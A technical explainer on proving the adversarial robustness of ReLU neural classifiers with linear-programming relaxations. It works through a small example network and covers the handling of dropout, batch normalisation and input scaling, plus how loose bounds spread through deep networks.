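# Certifying neural classifiers with linear programming: how the bound is formed, what its sign proves and how tight it is

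## What a robustness certificate claims

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one class from a fixed list. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one classifier and one input, no alteration within a stated limit changes the assigned class. Researchers began to want such proofs after the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person can hardly tell from ordinary ones but that a network misclassifies. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) describe the years that followed as an arms race in which new attacks repeatedly defeated existing defences, and they argue that only a guarantee against every permitted perturbation can end it. Their guarantee comes from a linear program, a simple and well-understood kind of optimisation problem.

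### Scores, margins and the perturbation set

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feed-forward network as a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies an activation function to the result. The activation relevant here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score, or logit, per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest score. Many classifiers then apply a softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so a proof about the prediction needs only the scores.

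The margin between a reference class and a rival is the reference class's score minus the rival's. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the network predicts the reference class whenever all nine are positive. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer plus a constant, so the margin is too. One can therefore fold the subtraction into the final layer and treat the margin as the single output of a slightly altered network, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) does.

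The perturbation set contains every input the certificate covers, usually every input within ε of the original in each coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, each pixel may independently become up to 0.1 lighter or darker. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also require the altered pixels to stay within the valid range. The set is a box defined by two linear inequalities per coordinate. A slightly rotated copy of the image may well lie outside the box, in which case the certificate does not apply to it.

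A robustness certificate claims that, for every rival class, the worst-case margin (the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set) is strictly positive. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that this is enough to guarantee the same prediction throughout the set. If every margin is positive at every point, the reference class has the largest score at every point. A margin of zero is not enough because two classes tie and the prediction depends on a convention (Bollig's gives a tie to the class with the lower number).

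What the proof shows also depends on the reference class. Wong and Kolter use the true label when they know it, and positive worst-case margins then prove that no permitted perturbation causes a misclassification. For a new input with no known label, they use the class that the network predicts. Positive margins then prove only that the prediction stays the same under every permitted perturbation, and that prediction may be wrong.

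Questions of this form are standard enough that verification tools compete on them every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden ReLUs and three classes:

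z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

A = b, B = z1 + z2, C = z1 − z2

The score of class A is a constant b, which we take to be positive. The original input is (0, 0), where B and C are both zero, so the network predicts A with a margin of b over each rival. Each coordinate may move by ε, which makes the perturbation set a square. At its corners the network gives these values:

| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | A − B | A − C |
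|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, ε) | 2ε | 0 | b − 2ε | b − 2ε |
| (ε, −ε) | 0 | 2ε | b − 2ε | b + 2ε |
| (−ε, ε) | 0 | 0 | b | b |
| (−ε, −ε) | 0 | 0 | b | b |

For class B, it is enough to check the corners of the square. A ReLU of a linear function is convex, meaning that its value at a weighted average of points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those points. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so B is convex. Every point of the square is a weighted average of the four corners, so B is never larger at that point than at the corner where B is largest. Its maximum over the square is 2ε, and the worst-case margin A − B is b − 2ε.

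For class C, checking the corners gives the right maximum but doesn't prove it, because subtracting z2 makes C non-convex. The proof is that C is at most z1, since z2 is never negative, and z1 is at most 2ε, since x1 + x2 cannot exceed 2ε. C reaches 2ε at the corner (ε, ε), where z2 is zero, so the worst-case margin A − C is also b − 2ε.

The prediction A is therefore robust exactly when b is greater than 2ε. With b = 1 and ε = 0.4, both worst-case margins are 0.2. With ε = 0.6, they are −0.2, and the input (0.6, 0.6) is an adversarial example because A still scores 1 while B and C both score 1.2.

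### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Testing perturbed inputs can reveal that a classifier is not robust, but it cannot prove robustness, however many inputs are tested. Suppose that ε = 1 and b = 1.98 in the example network, so that both worst-case margins are −0.02. Class C scores higher than A only in a sliver beside the corner (1, 1), which covers about one part in 27,000 of the square. A thousand random samples would all miss that sliver about 96% of the time, though they would very probably detect class B, which scores higher than A in a strip along the whole right-hand edge. Sampling can miss such regions even more easily for images, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions rather than two.

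Attacks use a more directed search than random sampling. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the network's error and moves back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. PGD can still fail, as it can in the example network. In the left-hand quarter of the square, both ReLUs output zero and all three scores are constant, so there is no slope to follow. A search that starts there stays there and misses any misclassified input at the right-hand edge. Restarting from random points solves this in such a small network, but nobody can say how many restarts are enough in a large one.

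Tjeng and colleagues measured how much an attack can miss by running PGD alongside an exact method on classifiers of handwritten digits. For one network at ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of the test images, close to the true figure of 4.38%. For a network of the same architecture trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% and the true figure was 48.98%, so PGD failed to find an existing adversarial example for nearly one test image in ten.

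### Why exact minimisation is hard

A proof needs either the true minimum of the margin or a number certain to lie below it. The true minimum is easy to compute for the example network. Each of its two ReLUs is either on (positive input, passed through) or off (output zero), so there are four possible patterns. The diagonals of the square divide it into four triangles, one for each pattern. Within a triangle, every score is a linear function of the input. In the right-hand triangle, for example, both ReLUs are on, so B equals 2x1 and C equals 2x2. Minimising a linear function over a triangle is easy, and the smallest of the four minima is the worst-case margin.

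Case-splitting, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls this procedure, works in principle for any ReLU network, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The paper's networks, built for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, have 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Many patterns never occur inside a given perturbation set, and the paper's algorithm, Reluplex, delays splitting for as long as it can. Even so, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest damaging perturbation for a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons.

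Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any algorithm will do well on all networks. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a permitted input that leads to a specified output is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and such a method would also solve thousands of other problems believed to be intractable. The original proof, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, had gaps in both parts, membership in NP and NP-hardness. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs them. In the repaired proof, the difficulty lies in finding the on-off pattern of the ReLUs. Once the pattern is fixed, a linear program solves the remaining problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), so the whole problem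 is polynomial for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. A certificate asserts that none does, and Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding robustness over a box is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A vulnerable network always has a short proof of its vulnerability, namely a suitable on-off pattern for its ReLUs, but no one knows a form of proof that is short for every robust network. Wurm also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if every activation is the identity, so the ReLUs make it hard.

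Verification can remain hard even when the network's shape is restricted. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with just one layer, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves it for two-layer networks by reduction from a problem about cutting a weighted graph in two. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, find that verifying feed-forward networks only four neurons wide is NP-complete when their depth is unbounded.

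These results are about the worst instances, and a particular network may be far easier. Tjeng and colleagues verified one with more than 100,000 ReLUs. In a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, they could determine in advance that all but about 121, on average, stayed either on or off over the whole perturbation set. But a given trained network may not be this easy, which is the reason to compute something that takes less computation than the true minimum.

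### Linear programs and the safety of a relaxed bound

A linear program is the problem of minimizing a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations or inequalities. The feasible set contains every combination of values that satisfies all these constraints. Most of the certification problem already has this form. Linear inequalities define the perturbation set, linear equations define each layer's sums, and the margin is a weighted sum plus a constant.

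A linear program cannot exactly represent a ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive. The feasible set of a linear program is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A ReLU maps −1 to 0 and 1 to 1, so a feasible set that includes the input-output pairs (−1, 0) and (1, 1) must also include their midpoint, (0, ½), even though a ReLU maps 0 to 0. The linear program therefore replaces the ReLU with a few linear inequalities that every true input-output pair satisfies. This replacement, called a relaxation, enlarges the feasible set to include pairs that the ReLU cannot produce.

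Enlarging the feasible set cannot raise the minimum, because the point that gave the smallest margin in the original set is still in the larger one. The minimum of the relaxed program, the LP bound, therefore never exceeds the worst-case margin, so if the LP bound is positive, the worst-case margin is positive too. Wong and Kolter put the same reasoning in terms of outputs. If no point in a convex region enclosing every reachable output changes the class, no reachable output does. Zhao distinguishes soundness, which comes from containing every true activation, from tightness, which comes from containing little else.

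A deliberately crude relaxation of the example network ignores that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs and keeps only the fact that each lies between 0 and 2ε. This makes the pair z1 = z2 = 2ε feasible, although no input in the square produces it, and lowers the bound on A − B from the true b − 2ε to b − 4ε. The bound on A − C remains exact at b − 2ε, because its minimum is at z1 = 2ε and z2 = 0, which the input (ε, ε) produces. With b = 1 and ε = 0.3, both true worst-case margins are 0.4, while the relaxed bounds are −0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. The relaxation therefore proves that C can never overtake A, but it doesn't establish whether B can, even though the true margin rules that out.

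### Complete and incomplete verifiers

In terms taken from logic, a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). A relaxed linear program used alone is sound but incomplete. Some complete verifiers keep the on-off choice of each ReLU, either as an integer variable in a mixed-integer program or as a logical alternative for a solver to explore. Others divide the problem into smaller pieces until a fast sound method can settle each one. Given enough time, complete verifiers return a certificate or an adversarial example for every input. Under a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, they leave some inputs undecided and so behave like incomplete ones.

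The digit classifier tested at ε = 0.4 shows how much robustness an incomplete verifier can miss. PGD had established that at least 39.22% of the test images were misclassified or open to attack. The relaxation-based method of Wong and Kolter gave an upper bound of 62.49%, and the complete verifier found the exact figure, 48.98%. So about 13.5% of the test images were correctly classified and robust, but the relaxed bound could not certify them.

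## Preparing the trained network: removing dropout and fixing the function

Every verifier, complete or incomplete, needs a fully specified function. Wong and Kolter define theirs by weight matrices and bias vectors, none of which are random. Many networks include a random step during training. The best-known is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Before building the linear program, one has to establish what the deployed network does with that step. A mistake here will not show up in the bound, because a solver returns a valid bound for whatever network it receives.

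### Dropout and its two scaling conventions

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) presents dropout as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new data. The method omits half of the hidden units at random on each training case, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues describe the general version, which keeps each unit independently with retention probability p. A network with n units therefore contains 2ⁿ "thinned" networks that share one set of weights, and one of them is updated each time a training case is presented.

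Prediction normally uses a single network with every unit present. If a unit was present half the time in training, the next layer now receives twice as much from it on average. There are two conventions for correcting this.

The original convention corrects after training by multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by p and leaving the biases unchanged. Inverted dropout corrects during training by dividing each surviving unit's output by p. This keeps the average right, so inference needs no correction. Srivastava and colleagues call the two methods equivalent if one adjusts the learning rate and each layer's initial weights to match.

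PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, follows the inverted convention. According to its *Dropout* page, the layer multiplies surviving values by 1/(1 − p) in training and returns its input unchanged in evaluation mode. In an example from the PyTorch forum thread *Dropout internal implementation*, with a dropout rate of one half, the input (2, 3) became (0, 6) and (4, 0) in training runs and stayed (2, 3) in evaluation. PyTorch defines p as the probability of dropping a unit, while the original paper defines it as the probability of keeping one. The two values are equal only at one half, so dropping 20% of units means p = 0.2 in PyTorch and p = 0.8 in the original paper.

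An inverted dropout layer can be deleted without changing the network's evaluation-mode output, or any margin, for any input. If the dropout layer d receives input z, and the next layer has weights W and constants c, then the next layer computes W·d(z) + c. In evaluation mode d(z) = z, so this equals Wz + c, which is what the layer computes when d is absent.

Under the original convention, dropout can be safely removed only after the weights have been multiplied by p, the probability of keeping a unit, using each layer's own value of p. Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop 20% of the input units and 50% of the hidden units, which gives factors of 0.8 and 0.5.

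The resulting network is a separate function that only approximates the average of the thinned networks. On handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues compared it with sampling thinned networks and averaging their predictions, which takes more computation. Averaging needed about 50 samples to match the single network's error rate. With more samples it did slightly better, but the difference was well within one standard deviation. Comparing accuracy is enough for choosing between the two as classifiers, but a certificate for one doesn't apply to the other, because two networks with the same error rate can have different worst-case margins at a given input.

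### A correct proof about the wrong network

The example network, with scores A = b, B = z1 + z2 and C = z1 − z2, shows the effect that the wrong convention can have. Suppose its developers trained it with inverted dropout at rate 1/2 on the hidden layer, and b = 1.8 and ε = 1. The deployed network uses the trained weights unchanged. A's worst-case margin over B at the input (0, 0) is b − 2ε = −0.2, and the input (1, 1) is an adversarial example because A scores 1.8 there, while B and C both score 2.

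Suppose the person preparing the certificate follows the original paper and halves the outgoing weights. B becomes (z1 + z2)/2 and C becomes (z1 − z2)/2. Neither can exceed 1 on the square, so both worst-case margins are 0.8. The proof is sound, but it applies only to the network with halved weights, which nobody runs.

Omitting a correction that the deployed network applies can be just as bad. Suppose instead that deployment follows the original convention and halves these weights, and take the input (2, 0) with ε = 0.5. Both ReLUs stay active throughout the perturbation set, so the deployed score of B is x1. B beats A by 0.2 at the original input, but x1 can fall to 1.5, which gives a worst-case margin of −0.3. A verifier that receives the unhalved weights computes a score of 2x1 for B and a worst-case margin over A of 1.2. The margin over C is also positive, so the verifier wrongly certifies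 B. Together, the two examples show that neither the smaller nor the larger weights are always safer to verify.

The errors arise because the scaling changes the weights but not the constants, which alters the balance between the constants and the weighted inputs, as in the example. In a network with no constants, halving one layer's outgoing weights would halve every score, since ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z)/2, and each margin would keep its sign.

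### What verification tools do with a dropout layer

Tool documentation often does not specify which convention applies. The MathWorks manual page for *estimateNetworkOutputBounds*, a function that bounds a network's outputs, has listed dropout among the supported layers since 2023 but does not explain how the function treats it. *Supported Architectures & Layers*, from the documentation of the verification tool NNV, describes 48 layer types. Dropout is not among them, although there is a generic placeholder for imported layers that the tool does not support. One example in the documentation of auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds by linear relaxation, trains a language network with a dropout rate of 0.5, and the verification command that follows has no dropout option.

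An exported network file may still contain the dropout layer. In ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks between programs, the *Dropout* specification says that the random form of the operator multiplies its input by a mask of zeros and ones and by 1/(1 − ratio), where ratio is the dropout rate. This is again the inverted convention, and a ratio of zero leaves the input unchanged. A PyTorch network exported in evaluation mode therefore needs no rescaling. A network from older or custom code may need it, and the only way to tell is to check the code that runs in deployment.

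Switching a PyTorch model to evaluation mode does not always turn off dropout. A reply in the forum thread *Will eval mode disable this dropout?* explains that evaluation mode disables the standard dropout module. But PyTorch also offers dropout as a function with its own training flag, and a model whose code sets that flag to true keeps dropping units at inference.

### Networks that keep dropout on

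Some developers deliberately leave dropout on after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they run the network several times on the same input with different random masks, average the results and treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. A certificate for the network without dropout does not cover such a system.

In the example network with b = 1.8 and ε = 0.5, both worst-case margins are 0.8 without dropout. With inverted dropout left on, each hidden unit outputs either 0 or 2z. At the input (0.5, 0.5), z1 is 1 and z2 is 0, so B and C both score 2 whenever the mask keeps the first unit. Half of all runs therefore misclassify an input that the certificate appears to cover. Averaging the scores of three runs lowers the failure rate to one in eight, since the average exceeds 1.8 only if all three masks keep the unit.

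One can certify every mask at once by handing the choice of mask to the adversary. For each unit subject to dropout at rate 1/2, add a variable z′ for its output after the mask, with the constraints

0 ≤ z′ ≤ 2z

and let the next layer read z′ in place of z. The two real possibilities, 0 and 2z, are the ends of this interval, so the program leaves out no mask. For a general dropout rate q, the upper limit is z/(1 − q). A positive bound then covers every single run and every average over runs, because an average of positive margins is positive.

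In the example, the margin over B is lowest when both units survive. B is then 2(z1 + z2), which reaches 4ε, so the exact worst case is b − 4ε. Over the square, the input to each ReLU runs from −2ε to 2ε, and the tightest linear relaxation of a single ReLU lets its output rise as far as the straight line joining the ends of its graph. That line is ε + (x1 + x2)/2 for z1 and ε + (x1 − x2)/2 for z2. Their sum is 2ε + x1, which can reach 3ε, while the true maximum of z1 + z2 is 2ε. Dropout doubles the 3ε to 6ε, so the LP bound is b − 6ε. With b = 5 and ε = 1, the network predicts A under every mask with a margin of at least 1, but the LP bound is −1, too low to prove this. For C, the exact worst case and the LP bound are both b − 4ε, because the relaxed program reaches its minimum at (ε, ε) with the second unit dropped, and the real network can produce the same value there.

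A more serious drawback than looseness is that this guarantee can hold for at most one predicted class. One of the masks drops every unit in the layer, which makes the network return the same class for every input. In the example that class is A, so no input that the network normally assigns to B or C can receive an all-masks certificate. The same limit applies to any network that drops the units of a whole layer independently.

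A weaker adversary might drop only a limited number of units. Srivastava and colleagues mention earlier work by others that trained models against such an adversary, though only models without hidden units. If an upper bound u on z is known, the linear program can include this limit by adding one variable m per unit, between 0 (dropped) and 1 (kept). The constraints z′ ≤ 2um and z′ ≥ 2z − 2u(1 − m), together with the earlier ones, force z′ to 0 when m is 0 and to 2z when m is 1, and a cap on the sum of the values 1 − m limits how many units are dropped. With 1,000 units and a dropout rate of one half, fewer than one run in a billion drops more than 600 units, so a certificate that covers all masks with up to 600 dropped units holds on all the other runs.

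That is already a probabilistic guarantee, which is usually the more sensible kind to seek for a random network. The best-known method that gives one, randomized smoothing, randomizes the input. It classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common class. Salman and colleagues note that it certifies only with high probability, and they place it outside their framework of convex relaxations. Its proof relies on a sample, which may be unrepresentative. A positive LP bound avoids this risk, but it applies only to the function encoded in the linear program.

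Srivastava and colleagues also tried multiplying each unit's output by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1. Removing this noise at inference requires no rescaling, because the mean is already 1. If the noise stays on, the all-masks approach doesn't work, because the multiplier has no upper or lower limit and so no finite interval can replace 0 ≤ z′ ≤ 2z.

### Batch normalisation, softmax and the scale of ε

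Batch normalisation rescales a unit's weighted sum using a mean and a standard deviation. During training these come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. At inference the network uses stored values μ and σ, and the operation turns the sum w·z + c into γ(w·z + c − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned constants. This is also a weighted sum, with weights γw/σ and constant γ(c − μ)/σ + β, so one can fold the operation into the layer before it. NNV does this during verification. *DNN Simplification* in DNNV, a toolkit that prepares networks for different verifiers, describes the same step and requires the simplified network to give the same output as the original for every input. Removing dropout should also leave the output unchanged for every input.

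A final softmax can be removed, since the margins use only the scores. MathWorks advises computing bounds at the last fully connected layer and removing any layers after it.

Input normalisation needs more care, because it changes the meaning of ε. Many networks subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation s, so a perturbation of ε in the pixel becomes ε/s in the network's input. With ε = 0.03 and s = 0.25, the correct half-width is 0.12. Someone who enters 0.03 after normalisation certifies a change of only 0.0075 in the pixel, a quarter of the stated ε. Colour channels often have different values of s, so the box has different widths in different coordinates. The limits of the valid pixel range must be normalised too. It is usually safer to make normalisation the first layer of the verified network and state ε on the pixel scale. MathWorks' function accepts several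 standard normalisations in this position.

### Comparing the exported and deployed networks

A proof about the exported network does not show that the export was faithful. LeanDojo's *Verification* chapter, which describes a verification system built on a proof assistant, acknowledges this limit. Its theorems concern an explicit graph of operations, and results from outside tools enter through named trust boundaries. The step from the deployed program to the exported network should have its own check.

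The simplest check is to run both networks on the same large set of inputs and compare all the scores, allowing for small rounding differences. Libraries make this easy. For instance, a model prepared for bounding in auto_LiRPA still runs as an ordinary network.

Comparing the networks only at the original input can miss an error. In the first scaling error above, with b = 1.8 and ε = 1, the correct and the halved network give identical scores at the original input (0, 0), where both hidden units are zero, and throughout the left-hand quarter of the square. At a random point of the square their scores differ with probability three quarters, so ten random points would all miss the error about once in a million attempts. Comparing only the predicted classes is much less likely to reveal the error, because the two networks disagree about the class on just over 5% of the square. Ten random points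 would miss that disagreement more than half the time.

It also helps to run the deployed network repeatedly on each input. If an input's scores vary by more than rounding error, some random step is still active. The inputs should include some that switch many hidden units on, since dropping a unit whose output is already zero changes nothing.

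## Building the linear program

Building the linear program for a fixed network takes five steps: writing the perturbation set as inequalities, bounding the input to every ReLU, sorting the ReLUs by those bounds, relaxing the ones that might be either on or off, and minimising the margin once for each rival class. The second step usually takes most of the computing time, and loose bounds there weaken every later step.

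### The perturbation set and the first layer

The program's first variables are the coordinates of the perturbed input x′. A box of half-width ε around the original input x gives two inequalities for each coordinate j:

xⱼ − ε ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ xⱼ + ε

If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the lower limit becomes the larger of 0 and xⱼ − ε, and the upper limit becomes the smaller of 1 and xⱼ + ε. The set is still a box, but the range is half as wide for any pixel that starts out pure black or pure white, which includes most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. Wong and Kolter's linear program omits the limits of 0 and 1. A certificate from it is still valid, but the program also covers inputs that are not images, and one of those inputs can cause certification to fail.

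Each ReLU then gets two variables, h for its input (the pre-activation) and z for its output. Its pre-activation bounds are two numbers l and u such that l ≤ h ≤ u for every input in the perturbation set. In the first hidden layer they are easy to compute exactly. There h = w·x′ + c, and h is lowest when every coordinate moves by ε against the sign of its weight:

l = w·x + c − ε(|w1| + … + |wn|)

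The upper bound u has a plus sign in front of ε. In the example network, the two hidden ReLUs receive h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, and the original input is (0, 0), so both have l = −2ε and u = 2ε. Later layers are harder to bound because their inputs are outputs of ReLUs, and the methods for doing so differ greatly in how much computation they need and how good their bounds are.

### Sorting the ReLUs

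The bounds divide the ReLUs into three groups. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is off for every input in the box, and the program contains the equation z = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on, and the equation is z = h. Both equations are linear and exact. Only the remaining ReLUs, with l < 0 < u, need a relaxation, and these are called unstable. If a network has no unstable ReLUs over the box, every score is linear on the box and the LP bound equals the worst-case margin.

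For an unstable ReLU, three inequalities replace the equation z = max(0, h):

z ≥ 0

z ≥ h

z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of z against h, the points that satisfy all three inequalities form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The first two inequalities hold for any ReLU, and the ReLU function is the larger of their right-hand sides. The third requires h to be on or below the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together, the three inequalities imply l ≤ h ≤ u, so the program needs no separate constraint for these bounds.

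The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no linear program can be tighter for a single ReLU considered alone, though constraints that join several neurons can give tighter programs. The triangle is tallest at h = 0, where the ReLU's output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). This excess is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, and 5 for −10 and 10, but just under 0.1 for −0.1 and 10, because it is always smaller than both u and −l. An unstable ReLU with one bound close to 0 therefore adds little error, however far the other bound is from 0.

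Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced this relaxation as part of an exact search. His tool, Planet, searches for an on-off pattern that violates the property, and the linear approximation of the whole network helps rule out patterns early. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Planet's relaxation is tighter than the one in Reluplex. Wong and Kolter credit Ehlers with the triangle but drop the search. They take the relaxed bound itself as the certificate and train networks to improve it. They also compute l and u by a different method.

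The sorting step is necessary for soundness as well as accuracy. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, point out that the triangle inequalities are wrong for a ReLU that is always on or always off. In the example network at the input (2, 0) with ε = 0.5, h1 and h2 both lie between 1 and 3, so both ReLUs are always on. The third inequality becomes z ≤ 3(h − 1)/2, and combining it with z ≥ h gives h ≥ 3. Both pre-activations would have to equal 3, which requires x1 = 3, but x1 cannot exceed 2.5. The program therefore has no feasible point. By convention the minimum of an infeasible program is plus infinity, which careless code could read as a certificate with a very large margin.

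Anderson and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring l ≤ 0 ≤ u. A programmer can meet this requirement by replacing a positive l or a negative u with 0. The same three inequalities then handle every ReLU correctly. If a ReLU is always on, the third inequality becomes z ≤ h, which together with z ≥ h gives z = h. If it is always off, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0, which together with z ≥ 0 gives z = 0.

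### The full program

Suppose that the network has K hidden layers. Write z⁽⁰⁾ for the perturbed input, h⁽ᵏ⁾ and z⁽ᵏ⁾ for the inputs and outputs of the ReLUs in layer k, and W⁽ᵏ⁾ and c⁽ᵏ⁾ for that layer's weights and constants. Let m be the final-layer weights of the reference class minus those of the rival, and m₀ the difference between their constants. The linear program is

minimise m·z⁽ᴷ⁾ + m₀

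subject to

- xⱼ − ε ≤ zⱼ⁽⁰⁾ ≤ xⱼ + ε for every input coordinate j
- h⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ᵏ⁾ for every hidden layer k
- z = 0 for every ReLU that is always off
- z = h for every ReLU that is always on
- z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and (u − l)z ≤ u(h − l) for every unstable ReLU

The numbers l and u are constants computed in the earlier steps. If they were variables, the last line would multiply variables together and the program would not be linear.

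For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, the program has 1,184 variables, one for each pixel and two for each ReLU. It has 1,568 inequalities for the box, 200 equations for the weighted sums, and at most 600 inequalities for the triangles. A standard solver solves a program of this size easily.

With ten classes there are nine such programs, one for each rival. They share every constraint and differ only in m and m₀, so one can build the constraints once and solve the programs in parallel. Solving them separately does not weaken the bound, because the smallest of the nine minima equals the result of minimising the smallest margin in a single problem, which would not be linear. Subtracting the scores before bounding them, however, can give a tighter bound than bounding each score first. In the example network, B − C equals 2z2, which is never negative. Separate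 interval bounds show that B is at least 0 and C is at most 2ε, which proves only that B − C is at least −2ε.

Some papers state the same problem with the opposite sign. Anderson and colleagues, for instance, maximise a quantity that must not exceed zero, so their relaxation gives an upper bound.

### Solving the example network

For the example network at (0, 0), the third inequality becomes

z ≤ 2ε(h + 2ε)/(4ε) = h/2 + ε

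for both ReLUs. These are the same lines as in the dropout example, where their sum, x1 + 2ε, could reach 3ε. The program for class B minimises b − z1 − z2, so its LP bound is b − 3ε. The program reaches it at (ε, 0), for example, where both pre-activations equal ε. The triangle allows each output to be 1.5ε there, while the real ReLUs both output ε.

For class C, the program minimises b − z1 + z2. The crude relaxation, which let z1 and z2 take any values between 0 and 2ε, already gave the exact bound, b − 2ε. The linear program also keeps both outputs within that range, so its bound is at least as tight and therefore also exact, even though both ReLUs are unstable.

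The difference comes from the shape of the triangle. Its lower edges are the ReLU function, so a ReLU causes error only when a larger output improves the objective. Even then it causes none if h reaches u, where the triangle narrows to a single point. In the program for C, only a larger z1 improves the objective, and h1 can reach 2ε. In the program for B, increasing either output improves the objective, but h1 + h2 = 2x1 cannot exceed 2ε, so the two pre-activations cannot both reach 2ε.

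For B, the linear program gives a tighter bound than the crude relaxation's b − 4ε. With b = 1 and ε = 0.3, the crude relaxation proved nothing about B, but the linear program gives a bound of 0.1, which proves that B cannot overtake A. As ε grows, the crude relaxation stops certifying the input at ε = 1/4 and the linear program stops at ε = 1/3, while the network is robust up to ε = 1/2.

### How loose early bounds spread

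In a network with one hidden layer, the pre-activation bounds over a box are exact. In a deeper network, the bounds for each layer depend on the relaxation of the layers before it, and the errors accumulate. Salman and colleagues list this among the main sources of looseness and warn that it may be serious in very deep networks.

Adding one more ReLU to the example network shows the effect. Let ε = 1, and let a fourth class D have the score

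D = 8·ReLU(z1 + z2 − 3.5)

In the real network z1 + z2 never exceeds 2, so the new ReLU is always off, D is always 0, and the worst-case margin A − D is b. Computing the new ReLU's bounds from the intervals for z1 and z2, which both run from 0 to 2, gives l = −3.5 and u = 0.5, so the ReLU counts as unstable. Its upper inequality is z ≤ (z1 + z2)/8, and D can be as large as z1 + z2. The rest of the program limits z1 + z2 to 3, so the LP bound on A − D is b − 3.

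The same constraints also imply that the new ReLU's input is at most 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the ReLU is off. But this does not tighten the triangle, which was built with the constant u = 0.5. Maximising z1 + z2 − 3.5 over the relaxed first layer beforehand gives u = −0.5, which puts the ReLU in the always-off group and gives the exact bound b. Solving the final program exactly therefore does not correct a loose l or u.

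Wong and Kolter describe the same problem as giving an adversary too much freedom to choose activations in later layers that no actual input produces. Tighter values of l and u, however, never lower the LP bound. The upper edge of the triangle joins two points on the ReLU's graph, and moving those points closer together lowers the edge everywhere between them. Anderson and colleagues prove for a one-layer network that the relaxed set for narrower bounds lies inside the set for wider ones, and note that the result extends to more layers.

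### Interval arithmetic

The fastest way to obtain the bounds is interval arithmetic, which computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. To find the lowest possible weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each incoming interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where the weight is negative. It does the reverse to find the highest. A ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

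Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because it treats the neurons of a layer as if they could vary independently. At the input (2, 0) with ε = 0.5, both ReLUs of the example network are always on, and C = z1 − z2 = 2x2 stays between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of z1 and z2, which both run from 1 to 3, so it bounds C between −2 and 2. This interval is twice as wide as the true range, which the linear program finds exactly because no ReLU is unstable.

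This error can grow very large over several layers. Wong and Kolter took a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, two outputs and random weights. With ε = 0.05, the first output stays between 1.81 and 1.85, and the second between −1.33 and −1.29. Their linear relaxation allows almost the same region. Naive layer-by-layer bounds put the first output between −11.68 and 13.47 and the second between −16.36 and 11.48. The first output therefore exceeds the second by at least 3.1 everywhere in the box, but the naive bounds allow a margin as low as −23.16.

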